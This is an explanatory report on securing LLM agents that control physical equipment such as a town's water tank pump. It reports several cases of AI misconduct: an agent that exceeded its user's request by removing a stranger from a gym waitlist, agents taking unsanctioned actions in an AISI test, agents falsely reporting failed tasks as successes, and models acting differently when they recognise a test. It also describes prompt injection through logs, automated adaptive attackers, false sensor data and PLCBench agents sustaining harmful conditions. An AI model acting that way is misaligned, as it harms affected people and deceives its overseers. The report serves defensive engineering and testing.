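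OpenAI's results are broadly similar. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures when attackers wrote directly to GPT-5.6 in a chat, and more when the text arrived through tools and outside content, as it would for the tank's agent. Newer versions are also not always more resistant. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's score for resisting known attacks on connected services fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the scores are read as the share of attacks that failed, successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. An automatic model update could therefore make a utility easier to attack.

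### Filters and adaptive attackers

A filter is a separate program, sometimes another language model, that checks text for planted instructions before the agent reads it. Filters tend to do well on attacks like those their makers anticipated. In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 texts planted in logs and Google's caught none, although both caught the same texts outside a log. The surrounding timestamps and error messages made the instructions look routine.

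An average detection rate can hide a weak spot. Dorzhiev's filter blocked all the known attacks but missed 10.2% of disguised ones, or 58 of 570 trials. All 58 misses came from two of the 19 disguises. One got through every time and the other in 28 of 30 trials, so an attacker who found either could get past the filter almost every time. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack.

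Filters designed for chatbots are also poorly suited to equipment because they look for content that is harmful in any setting, as Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*. Such a filter would not flag a request to fill a tank to 85%, even if that level were unsafe for that tank.

Adaptive attacks are the most severe test of a defence, because the attacker knows about the defence and keeps revising the malicious text until it succeeds. Many defences looked strong only because their inventors had tested them against a fixed list of attacks. Shah cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested.

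Software can now do this revising. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.1 is an old model by now, so the 84% doesn't measure current risk. The gap between the two rates is more worrying for a utility. If its own staff try to trick the agent for a week and fail, a more persistent automated attacker may still succeed.

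Monitoring helps somewhat. David C recommends recording what the model reads and writes and watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries. At the tank, a contractor who needed 15 attempts would leave 15 strange entries in the log, which a technician might well notice. But an attacker can practise on the same model elsewhere, as Burbano and colleagues assumed for their signs, and plant only the version that works.

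### Designs that keep text from choosing actions

David C's main advice is to constrain what the system can do, using ordinary software instead of the model's judgment. The narrow tool and the broker do this by limiting the commands available. Other designs also control how text can influence which permitted commands the agent chooses.

*NetInjectBench* compares several approaches on the same 240 attack trials.

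| Defence | Unsafe actions | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | |
| Marking untrusted text | 18.3% | |
| A second model call that doesn't see the untrusted text | 10.0% | |
| A ban on the configuration-change tool | 5.0% | Blocked every approved change |
| A check against trusted approval records | 0% | Allowed every approved change |

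When the model proposes a major change, the last check uses ordinary code to look in a separate system for an approval record that names the same device, tool and change, and to confirm that the maintenance window is open. The check ignores any claim of approval in the ticket, so an attacker can't pass it by writing there that a manager has approved the change. Shayoni and colleagues put the upper limit on the true failure rate in their test at 1.58%, and the agent still did something useful in 99.17% of the attack trials.

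The result holds only if attackers can't write to the approval system. In many small utilities the maintenance log and the approval record may be the same spreadsheet, so anyone who can plant text in the log could also forge an approval. The benchmark also covers only the agent's first action, so it doesn't show what happens when a harmless first action brings in planted text that affects the second.

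Robots can use a similar check. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that must deliver medicine to one room and sees a notice redirecting it to another. The detour is physically safe, so a collision check would allow it, but nobody authorised it. In the paper's design, the operator signs a digital description of the mission, including the robot, object, destination and time. Software checks each action against the signed mission and records where each piece of information came from. The robot can use text from a camera to learn about an obstacle, but not to change the destination.

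Two models followed planted changes in 109 of 240 trials, and the check rejected all 109, though the evaluation is preliminary. A rejection only keeps the robot from going to the wrong room. If the right room really has closed, someone has to sign a new mission before the medicine can be delivered.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system that goes further by fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the values the program needs from the untrusted text. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks each call against the utility's rules before making it.

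Suppose an operator asks for tomorrow's pumping schedule. The first model might write a program that reads the level and the log, extracts the sensor's condition from the log, calculates a target and sends it to the PLC. If someone has planted an instruction in the log to raise the high mark, it has no effect, because the program has no such step and the model that reads the log can't add one. This is the closest thing an agent has to a parameterised query, since the log can supply a value to the program but can't change its steps.

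CaMeL makes an agent somewhat less capable. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the protection. Many utilities would accept that loss for an agent that controls a pump, especially since scheduling follows much the same steps every day.

CaMeL may have a bigger drawback in work where unexpected things happen. An agent that plans before reading can't easily change course when a log entry describes a fault nobody anticipated, and handling such faults was a large part of the case for using an agent. The utility could have CaMeL handle the routine schedule and send anything unexpected to an operator.

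Even a perfect version would not catch a lie. If a contractor falsely reports that a repair is finished, the second model will correctly extract "finished" and the program will fill the tank. The utility can add a rule that no value from the log may raise the target without approval, but then an operator has to be asked each time. Or it can follow the advice of Watson and colleagues and compare several sources. The agent's software could require both the contractor's note and a closed work order from the crew's supervisor, so that one false statement would not be enough to get the tank filled.

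## Limits and checks outside the model

A pump responds to a command to fill a tank in the same way whether the command resulted from a note planted by an attacker, a stuck sensor or a lost minus sign. Engineers can therefore reduce the damage without knowing the cause, by putting limits on the equipment that the model cannot change. These limits work well against outcomes that engineers can describe in advance, such as an overflow, but less well against physically harmless commands that nobody should have given.

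### Interlocks and safety systems

Suppose engineers mount the tank's float switch at 90% of capacity, or 540 m³. If the tank holds 420 m³ when the pump starts, and the pump adds a net 80 m³/h, the switch cuts the pump's power after 1.5 hours, 45 minutes before the tank would overflow. If the switch sticks, a separate alarm at the same height gives staff 45 minutes to stop the pump another way.

The agent's highest permitted target is 85%, so the pump normally stops 30 m³ below the switch. If the switch were also set to 85%, ordinary filling would keep tripping it, and someone would eventually bypass it to keep working.

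A chemical plant needs a safety instrumented system, which might close a valve when the pressure in a vessel passes a limit, even if the ordinary controller shows nothing wrong. Running the safety system on separate hardware is not enough if it shares a network path with the ordinary controller. The Triton attackers, for example, reached a plant's safety controllers through an engineering computer. An agent may have a good reason to read a safety system's status, but it should have no account or connection that could change the settings.

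The protection an interlock gives depends on how often the plant needs it. Suppose the float switch fails once in every 100 times the water reaches it. If the PLC lets the water get that high once a year, the tank overflows about once a century. If an agent lets this happen every week, the tank overflows about once every two years. A utility should therefore suspend the agent after each trip and find the cause, even though the switch worked.

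Stopping the pump is also safe only for a while, because 540 m³ of water lasts the town 13.5 hours. A second switch near the bottom of the tank can raise an alarm when the water runs low, but letting it start the pump automatically would be dangerous while a crew is working inside.

Some limits need no electronics. An overflow pipe that can carry the pump's full flow of 120 m³/h to a drain would keep water out of basements even if every switch failed.

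### Commands that expire

An agent can fail just after sending a bad command, or leave a bad target in place by sending nothing more. An expiry time on each command deals with both problems. If the agent's command to fill the tank expires after 30 minutes, that command can add at most 40 m³. The agent can renew the command, but if it crashes or loses its connection, pumping stops at the expiry time without anyone having to act. The timer has to run in the PLC, because a crashed agent can't cancel its own command.

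When a command lapses, the PLC resumes its own level control. It stops the pump if the water is above the low mark, and starts it again when the water falls to that mark. Leaving the pump off would be a worse default, because an agent that failed on a Friday night could leave the town without water by Saturday.

The PLC's default can also be wrong. If a crew needs the water kept below 60% during a repair, the PLC's usual high mark may be well above that. An operator has to enter the temporary limit in the PLC itself so that it still applies when the agent's command lapses.

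CISA and its partners want owners to cover AI failures in their existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. The tank's owner could specify in the procedure who checks the marks when the agent goes offline and who may reconnect it.

*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fallback for a gateway that connects IoT devices to a network. Language models propose defences for the gateway. Ordinary software then makes the final choice from a fixed list of ten, checks that the chosen defences don't conflict or use too much computing power, and returns the gateway to a fail-safe baseline if a check fails. In tests with replayed attack traffic, the gateway never turned on conflicting defences, though the design guarantees this only for conflicts its builders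 have listed. The gateway didn't operate any physical equipment, but the same division of work would suit a pump.

A rate limit caps how often or how fast something may change. The PLC could limit the pump to four starts an hour, since frequent starts can overheat a motor. It could also limit increases in the target to five percentage points an hour, so that moving from 50% to 85% takes seven hours and staff have time to notice. The utility may need to fill the tank faster than the second limit allows, such as before a power cut, so an operator should be able to override that limit, but the agent should not.

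The table shows what the float switch adds to an expiring command, assuming the PLC's own marks have failed. The last two columns apply if the pump keeps running.

| Volume at the start | After one 30-minute command, without the switch | Time until the switch acts | Time until overflow if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m³ | 340 m³ | 3 hours | 3¾ hours |
| 420 m³ | 460 m³ | 1½ hours | 2¼ hours |
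| 510 m³ | 550 m³ | 22½ minutes | 1 hour 7½ minutes |
| 580 m³ | Overflow | Already open | 15 minutes |

A 30-minute limit would stop the pump in time if the tank were half full, but too late if it were nearly full. If engineers shortened the limit to ten minutes, a brief network fault would interrupt normal pumping. The float switch avoids this compromise because it responds to the water level.

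### Checking the sensors

Command expiry does not protect against a false level reading. If the sensor sticks at 200 m³, below the low mark of 300 m³, the PLC will keep filling the tank after the agent's command expires, because the PLC's own level control uses the same sensor.

A calculation can expose this fault. In 15 minutes of pumping, the tank should gain 20 m³, or 3.3% of its capacity. If the sensor is accurate to 1% of capacity, each reading may be off by 6 m³, so the measured rise should be between 8 and 32 m³, while a stuck sensor would show no rise. Ten minutes would be just long enough to distinguish a working sensor from a stuck one, and 15 minutes leaves some room for error.

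The check assumes that the town is drawing its usual 40 m³/h. If firefighters draw another 80 m³/h, the level will actually stay flat and the check will wrongly flag a working sensor. A flow meter on the outlet pipe solves this because the software can then compare the change in volume with the inflow and outflow.

A slowly drifting sensor is harder to catch. If the reading falls behind the true volume by 10 m³ every hour, the error in any 15-minute check is 2.5 m³, well within the sensor's tolerance, but after ten hours the reading is wrong by 100 m³. Detecting the drift takes either a second gauge or a comparison over a whole day.

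These checks are designed to detect faults, and an attacker can prepare for them. Electricity grids have long had this problem. Operators can't measure everything on a grid directly, so software combines meter readings with a model of the grid to estimate its condition, and rejects readings that don't fit. In *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) found that an attacker can make false readings agree with the model and pass the standard check. They demonstrated this in simulation, including cases where the attacker could reach only certain meters or had the resources to compromise only a few.

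Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, conclude that checks on whether readings agree have a built-in limit, because false readings that respect the physical relationships between measurements can look the same as genuine ones. An attacker can produce such readings without detailed knowledge of the grid. Xiao and Weng recommend adding defences that don't rely on this agreement.

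*Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system*, a 2026 review of grid monitoring, notes that parts of a grid may become unobservable even after someone detects an attack. Operators then know that they received false readings but can't see the true condition of those parts.

At the tank, an attacker who controls the PLC could pass the 15-minute check in the same way, so a second sensor is useful only if its readings reach staff without passing through the PLC. A pressure gauge at the base of the tank could report through its own modem, or the utility could check the pump's electricity meter, since a running motor draws power whatever the PLC reports. A technician could also hear the pump running even if the screen showed it was off. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage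 and their own senses.

If the sensors disagree, the software usually can't determine which one is right. It can stop accepting the agent's commands, call a person and rely on the float switch, which doesn't use any of the disputed readings.

### Sensible plans and safe steps

Ma and colleagues' survey of AI in robots and vehicles argues that a plan can make sense in words and still be physically unsafe. In one of its examples, a robot follows an instruction to grasp a fragile glass quickly, and so drops or breaks it. The text used to train language models includes a great deal about lifting glasses, but it rarely records the force, the friction or the exact point of contact.

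Running the tank's pump whenever electricity is cheap could be a sensible plan, but if the price changes every few minutes, the repeated starts and stops wear out the motor. The plan's wording gives no sign of this problem, but a limit on starts per hour prevents it.

Ma and colleagues also argue that safe steps can add up to an unsafe course. For example, a command that expires after 30 minutes might add 40 m³ of water, which is harmless when the tank holds 420 m³. A program that checks each command separately would approve five in a row, which would add 200 m³ when the tank has room for only 180.

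A daily cap on pumping must be combined with a limit on the tank's current water level. The town needs eight hours of pumping a day, so the utility might allow nine. If the agent used all nine hours in one stretch, it would add 720 m³, more than the tank can hold.

Routine steps can also add up across sites. If 50 agents read the same forecast and start 50 identical pumps together, the pumps draw 6,000 m³/h from the treatment works, which may not be able to supply it. The float switches, though working properly, would not trip because every tank would still have room. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) warns that unexpected behaviour in one part of an agent system can spread through later steps to the whole system. The utility therefore needs one limit that covers all the tanks, such as a maximum number of pumps running at once, enforced by a program outside the agents.

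Ma and colleagues conclude that checking an action once, before it starts, is fundamentally insufficient. Most of their evidence comes from robots, which must handle moving people and uncertain grips. The tank is much simpler, since an engineer can calculate its worst case from one volume and two flows. Still, a schedule that was safe when an operator approved it at 8 a.m. may be unsafe at noon if the town has used less water than expected. The PLC should check the limits when it carries out a command and keep checking them while the pump runs.

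### Safe actions that nobody authorised

None of these limits would stop a target of 50% on the day before a power cut, or a target of 85% that a contractor wanted for reasons of their own, because both are physically safe on an ordinary day. AuthGuard-R addresses this gap by checking a robot's actions against a mission the operator has signed.

Chepuri and Srivastava wrote 11 actions that were physically safe but outside the signed mission, such as carrying the wrong object. A safety check alone allowed all 11. Adding an authorisation check blocked them all and still allowed seven legitimate actions. Because they chose the 11 actions to pass the safety check, the result shows that a safety check can miss unauthorised actions, but not how often an attacker could exploit this.

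The tests with language models also support putting such checks outside the model. The check rejected all 109 unauthorised actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted change in about a fifth of trials, while the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B did so in 83% of trials with fixed wording and 60% with wording that another model kept revising. A utility that switched from Haiku to Qwen would face several times as many bad proposals, but the check would treat each one the same way.

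The check once let an unwanted action through. A robot was supposed to return to its base only if its battery was low, but the signed mission left out that condition, so the gate accepted an early return. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. Similarly, if the tank's operator signs a range of 50% to 85% and forgets the repair, the operator has authorised the agent to fill the tank during the repair.

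AuthGuard-R also rejects ordinary actions when it can't verify them, for instance because its clock or network has failed. That can stop useful work, so the design allows a short list of emergency actions approved in advance, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position. For the tank, the only action on that list could be returning to the PLC's own level control.

Chepuri and Srivastava tested only two small models, without a physical robot or simulator. An attacker who could change the signed missions or the checking software would defeat their design.

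### Harm without an intruder

An agent can also go further than anyone wanted even when nobody has planted an instruction. In August 2026, an Australian man's AI agent found a flaw in his gym's booking system and used it to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. According to *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the man was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent reported that it had tested this by removing the person in first place.

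Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the man's message as a request to move him up, while in Schneier's version he only asked whether the agent could. If Schneier is right, the agent treated a question as permission to experiment. In either version, he hadn't asked it to remove a stranger, and removing one person would have moved him only from fourth to third.

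ASD (2026) said the agent couldn't reverse the removal, and described the case as an example of unintended behaviour that its guidance had warned about. It calls this behaviour specification gaming, in which an agent achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intent.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test, run with some safeguards off, in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. It concludes that containment should not rely on the model to stay within its limits.

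Neither case involved physical equipment, but the gym's booking system had much the same weakness as an old PLC. The booking system didn't check whether the person cancelling a reservation had made it. A simple check on the server would have prevented the removal, whatever the agent was trying to do.

The tank's agent could end up in a similar position if it were instructed to minimise electricity costs. Letting the tank run low during expensive hours would lower the bill, and so would turning off an alarm that kept forcing the pump on. If an operator asked whether the tank could reach 95% before the weekend, the agent might try to fill it that far. The narrow tool and the float switch would stop it, as long as the agent had no other route to the PLC. The utility should also treat repeated refusals as a warning, because an agent that keeps requesting forbidden settings may be looking for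 a way around the limits.

### What human approval can catch

ASD recommends that people review and approve agents' actions, particularly where those actions could affect others. Such a review would probably have worked at the gym, because a request to cancel a stranger's reservation would have looked odd to almost anyone. Unusual values are also easy to catch on a control screen. The operator at Oldsmar, for example, reversed a chemical setting that was 111 times the normal level. But a reviewer may miss a planted change to a pumping schedule, because it can look ordinary.

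Reviewing routine schedules takes a lot of time and rarely catches a problem. An operator who reviews 50 schedules a day, at one minute each, spends 83 hours on 5,000 schedules over 100 days. If one of the 5,000 is bad, an operator who approves them all unread will be right 99.98% of the time. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss critical safety information that the AI has missed.

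The utility can test whether its operators are reading the schedules by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong one that the software discards if someone approves it. If operators miss half of these, the utility should expect approval to stop at most about half of similar mistakes.

Asking for approval only in unusual cases would reduce the number of requests people have to review, but "unusual" needs a careful definition. If the software accepts any target within five percentage points of the previous day's, the agent can raise the target from 50% to 85% in seven days without asking anyone. Comparing each target with a fixed normal level avoids this.

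Alarms have a similar problem. CISA and its partners note that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. They want owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, but don't say how many false alarms are too many. With 50 pumps that each run eight hours a day, the 15-minute sensor check runs 1,600 times a day. If 1% of those checks wrongly report a fault, operators get 16 false alarms a day. If a sensor really sticks once a month, they get about 480 false alarms for each real one, and will probably start to dismiss all of them.

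Requiring two failed checks in a row would cut the false alarms to about one every six days if the errors were independent. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because a long spell of heavy water use can cause both checks to fail. Waiting for the second check would also delay the alarm by 15 minutes, during which a tank gains another 20 m³.

An alarm is useful only if someone can respond in time. For example, an operator who checks the alarm screen every 30 minutes, needs 10 minutes to work out what is wrong, and has a 40-minute drive to the tank could take up to 80 minutes to get there after an alarm.

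| What raises the alarm | Time left before overflow, without the float switch | Can the operator get there? |
|---|---|---|
| One failed sensor check, 15 minutes after filling starts at 420 m³ | 2 hours | Yes |
| Two failed checks in a row | 1¾ hours | Yes |
| The water reaches 85% | 67½ minutes | Not always |
| The water reaches 90% | 45 minutes | Only if the operator sees the alarm at once and hurries |

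An operator who can stop the pump remotely doesn't have to drive to it, but a remote stop relies on the network and perhaps on a PLC that an attacker controls. If a process becomes dangerous in seconds, no person can respond in time, so it needs an automatic limit.

An operator may also see the same false information as the agent. If the screen shows 200 m³, approving more pumping is reasonable. According to the 2026 review of grid monitoring, undetected false readings can lead a grid operator to take actions that endanger the system. An approval request for the tank should therefore include a reading from the second gauge and the log entry that prompted the change, so that the operator has something to compare with the screen.

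When AI updates control logic directly, CISA and its partners suggest requiring a person to step in at particular points, such as when the process crosses a safety threshold or changes state. Chepuri and Srivastava expect waiting for supervisors to be the main delay in their design, taking far longer than the computing. They would let a supervisor approve a class of low-risk actions in advance for one mission, but would limit approval of a high-risk action to one robot and one mission, with an expiry time. At the tank, an unanswered request should lapse, leaving the PLC in control.

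Human approval is useful for rare actions that look unusual and leave hours to decide. It is a poor main defence against harmful commands that look routine, and it can't replace the float switch.

### Running the tank by hand

If the agent fails and nobody trusts the PLC, staff have to run the pump themselves, as the Ukrainian crews did with their breakers. For the tank, they need a switch at the pump that disconnects the PLC's commands, a gauge that doesn't depend on the PLC, and someone who knows how to use both. Filling the tank from 300 to 510 m³ takes a little over two and a half hours, and the town then has five and a quarter hours before the tank is back at 300 m³.

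One technician can run a single tank by hand but not 50. A utility with many tanks should decide in advance which ones it would run by hand first, probably those with the least storage or those that supply a hospital. It also needs written procedures and regular practice. Letting the PLCs run most of the tanks without the agent is much easier, provided staff have confirmed that nobody has altered the PLCs' programs.

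Staff should also check how the manual switch is wired. On some pumps, manual mode bypasses every automatic control, possibly including the float switch. If the float switch is bypassed, a technician who starts the pump and leaves could cause the same flood as a misled agent. The float switch should cut the pump's power in manual mode too, and staff can only be sure it does by running the pump in that mode and lifting the float.

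## Testing an agent before it controls equipment

An AI agent is harder to test than a float switch, which a technician can test by lifting it and which will probably do the same thing next time. The agent can respond differently to identical inputs, and nobody can list every log entry it might read. A utility therefore has to test an agent many times, starting where its mistakes do no harm.

CISA and its partners recommend that owners begin on equipment built for testing, where rough simulations let them try many versions quickly. Owners should then use more realistic systems, including real controllers connected to a simulated process (hardware in the loop). They should test the AI on a working plant only after these steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar approach to permissions, with access expanded or reduced according to the results. For the tank,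 this advice suggests four stages.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Result that should stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the agent handles hundreds of different days and faults | Real delays, and faults the simulation leaves out | An overflow, an empty tank or a higher electricity bill than with the timer |
| Real PLC, simulated tank | Whether limits and expiry times work on the actual controller | Worn equipment, wiring faults and how staff respond | The PLC accepts a forbidden command, or fails to take over when a command expires |
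| Reading only, live plant | Whether the agent copes with real readings and log entries | What its commands would have done | A draft command that would have caused harm, or that nobody can explain |
| Limited commands, live plant | Whether the water level follows the commands | Rare failures and determined attackers | The float switch trips, or the agent's report disagrees with a separate gauge |

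In the last stage, the agent might control one tank within a narrow range, during working hours, with a technician at the pump.

### What a simulation leaves out

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested agents on a simulated chemical plant with 20 combinations of faults, such as a failed pump. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 cases. In one set of runs, an agent using a small OpenAI model cut this to nine. When fixed rules or a simulator first checked each action the agent proposed, the number fell to five or six. When a second language model judged the proposals instead, it was 11, more than with no check. Each case ran only once, so a difference of two stops could be chance, but the result doesn't support using one model as a safeguard on another.

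The simulated plant also paused while the model generated its response. After one of the pump failures, the plant would stop in about seven minutes, so a slow model could do much better in this test than on a real plant. The delay matters less for the tank, which gains only 1.3 m³ in a minute of pumping. The simulator that checked the proposals was an exact copy of the simulated plant, but no utility has an exact simulator of its real plant.

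*SimVerity* (2026) describes tests in which a door sensor switched a lamp. Some actions that passed in software failed on the real devices, depending on the direction of the change and how the researchers observed it. A utility therefore can't allow for real equipment by lowering software results by a fixed percentage. It should test starting and stopping the pump separately.

### From access to physical effect

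*PLCBench*, published by Zhou and colleagues in August 2026, is the main study of the gap between reaching a controller and affecting a process. It connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated processes, such as a water tank and a heater. Agents from each of five model families made three attempts at each pairing of PLC and process, for 240 runs in all. Every agent's task was to cause harm, for example by keeping the tank more than 85% full, and a run succeeded only if the harmful condition lasted 30 seconds.

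| How far the run got | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before getting a valid reading from the PLC | 98 | 40.8% |
| Got a reading but made no relevant change | 5 | 2.1% |
| Made a relevant change, but the harmful condition didn't last | 62 | 25.8% |
| Sustained the harmful condition | 75 | 31.3% |

A change was relevant if the PLC accepted it and it affected a value used to control the process. If the researchers had counted every such change as a success, they would have reported 137 successes instead of 75. In 40 of the 62 runs in the third row, the agent disturbed the process for at least five seconds but couldn't keep it in the required condition against the PLC's own control.

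In a separate comparison, the group gave agents either basic information about the process or more detailed information that included recent trends, with 90 runs each on two of the PLCs. Among runs that made a relevant change, 44.2% succeeded with the basic information and 64.0% with the detailed information.

Two cautious inferences follow for an agent that a utility connects on purpose. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either of them directly.

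The first is that a clearly labelled tool removes the obstacle that stopped 98 runs. The agents in those runs had to work out how to communicate with an unfamiliar controller, whereas the tank's agent has a tool that already does so. The study's 60 runs on a software controller with one common protocol support this inference, because every agent made a relevant change. Only half of those 60 runs succeeded, so controlling the process was still difficult even with easier access. A utility should still assume that an attacker who persuades its agent will get past the stage where many of the tested agents failed.

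The results also suggest that access to readings carries risk. Agents with the detailed information succeeded more often, even though it consisted only of readings. These agents could also send commands, so the result doesn't show that an agent with access only to readings could damage a plant. But someone who obtained the readings could use them later through another route. Zhou and colleagues recommend that access to detailed monitoring data not automatically include permission to change anything.

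A connection meant only for reading may also allow changes. In 141 of the 142 runs that got a valid reading, the PLC also accepted a change, although the researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes. Before the read-only stage begins, the utility should try to send a harmless change through the agent's connection and confirm that the PLC or gateway refuses it.

Because the tested agents were trying to cause harm, the 31.3% is a rough guide to what an attacker might achieve with an agent's help, not an estimate of how often a pumping agent would cause damage by accident. It is rough because the processes were simulated, no operators intervened and newer models would probably succeed more often.

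A utility can check its test equipment the way the researchers did. Before running any agent, they left each combination alone for an hour to confirm that nothing went wrong by itself. They then used a script to show that the harmful condition was possible. For the tank, staff could turn off the limits on the test PLC and check that the simulated tank overflows. Without this check, a test with no overflows might only mean that the simulation can't produce one.

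The utility also has to decide what counts as a failure. In the study's water tank, the PLC began forced draining at 90%, but 25 of the 34 runs that made a relevant change kept the level above 85% for the full 30 seconds. If the agent's highest permitted target is 85%, the utility should investigate any level clearly above that, even if the float switch at 90% never trips.

### Scoring from physical records

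Zhou and colleagues scored each run from records of network traffic, the PLC and the simulated process, and ignored what the agent said it had done. If an agent falsified a sensor value, the score still used the true simulated level. A live tank has no perfect record of its level, so the utility should score the agent from the separate gauge and the pump's electricity meter.

Research on office and software tasks shows why an agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined failed tasks in simulated customer service. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. The figure was 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the customer's check may not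 explain the whole gap.

An agent asked to check its own work can still report a failure as a success. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) reports 56 trials in which agents had to achieve a result by a deadline. They failed to do so in 23 trials but accepted 21 of these as successful, and in 20 of the 21 the agent had looked at the system before reporting. At the tank, an agent could confirm that the PLC had stored a target of 70% and report success while a tripped breaker kept the pump off. The score should depend on whether the water reached 420 m³ on time.

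Whether an agent passes should also depend on what happens after it finishes. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired faults in running business software. The researchers kept sending traffic for three minutes after the agent had finished and checked whether the repair survived events such as a restart. The best model passed 64.3% of the time. A similar test for the tank would restart the PLC after the agent's command and check the tank's level an hour later.

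Automatic scoring makes mistakes as well. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) found errors in the programs that decide whether simulated robots have completed a task. Correcting them changed about 3% to 5% of the verdicts on one benchmark. That is a serious problem if the utility wants to show that its agent fails less than 1% of the time, so someone should inspect a sample of the passing runs by hand.

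### What 300 clean trials show

If the agent completes 300 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have come up yet.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated controllers, gives the result as

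upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/N),

where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With N = 300, the bound is 0.99%, or about 1%.

An agent that sends a command every half-hour sends 48 a day. At a failure rate of 0.99%, it would fail about once every two days. The agent may be far better than this, but 300 trials without a failure can't rule out that rate. To lower the bound to one failure a year, the utility would need about 52,500 trials without a failure, which would take three years at 48 a day on the live tank.

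A simulation can run trials much faster than a real PLC, which runs in real time. Zhou and colleagues used 118 hours of controller time for 240 runs, or about half an hour each. At that rate, 300 trials would occupy one PLC for about six days. It therefore makes sense to run most of the trials in simulation and use the real PLC for a smaller number that depend on its behaviour.

The trials also have to be independent and varied. If all 300 begin with 420 m³ and an ordinary log, they provide little evidence of how the agent would handle a nearly full tank. A week in the read-only stage produces 336 proposed commands, but many of them will be based on the same few log entries, so one misleading entry could spoil dozens of commands in a row.

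The utility should also fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and after each failed test the contractor makes a small change that doesn't help and begins another 300 trials. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of producing no failures, so the chance of at least one clean result in 14 attempts is about 50%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a more flexible method that updates the bound as results come in and lets testers stop once the chance of a new failure is low enough.

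### Attackers who adapt

All of these calculations assume that the agent will meet situations like those in the tests, but an attacker can choose the situation. Suppose that one in 10,000 possible log entries would make the agent set a dangerous target. A test with 300 random entries would include none of these dangerous entries 97% of the time. But an attacker who found one by practising on another copy of the model could use it every day, and the agent might fail every day despite its excellent test result.

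Statistical methods that try to allow for such attackers can become too cautious to be useful. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a procedure that was supposed to certify at least 80% of safe cases. It never gave false assurance, but only because it certified nothing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which concerns agents with dangerous capabilities, warns against treating statistical certificates as unconditional safety claims, because they depend on assumptions that audits don't test.

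The utility should therefore report the agent's failure rate in ordinary operation, with its upper bound. It should separately report the results from testers who know the defences and keep revising their planted text, including how many attempts they made. If these testers get the agent to issue a harmful command, the utility needs to know whether the narrow tool and the float switch still prevent damage.

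A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of this and say that current methods for evaluating agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording. Fu and colleagues tried to keep models from recognising the test by using plain instructions and removing signs of it. When simulating the tank, testers can use copies of real log entries and the same tool names as the live system. They can then compare the agent's behaviour in simulation with the commands it drafts on the live plant. A clear difference would be a reason not to let it send commands.

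### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of model, tools, permissions and equipment. In the *PLCBench* study, success rates ranged from 10.4% to 79.2% across models given the same instructions and tools. A new version of a model may differ less from the old one than models from different companies differ from each other, but the utility can't know that without testing the new version.

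| Change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| New model version or new standing instructions | Simulation |
| New tool, wider range or extra permission | Simulation |
| New people or systems that can write text the agent reads | Simulation, with new planted-text tests |
| New PLC program, or a change to its limits | Real PLC with a simulated tank |
| New sensor, pump or pipe | Update the simulated tank, then start again from simulation |
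| New scoring software | Recheck the test equipment and rescore earlier trials |

An agent's results can also get worse without any change to the agent, because, as CISA and its partners warn, models can become less accurate as a process changes. If new houses raise the town's water use from 40 to 60 m³/h, the tank will fill at 60 m³/h instead of 80 while the pump runs, and a schedule based on the old figure will leave it lower than expected. The utility could return the tank to the PLC's level control if the tank's volume ends more than 30 m³ from the forecast on two days in a month.

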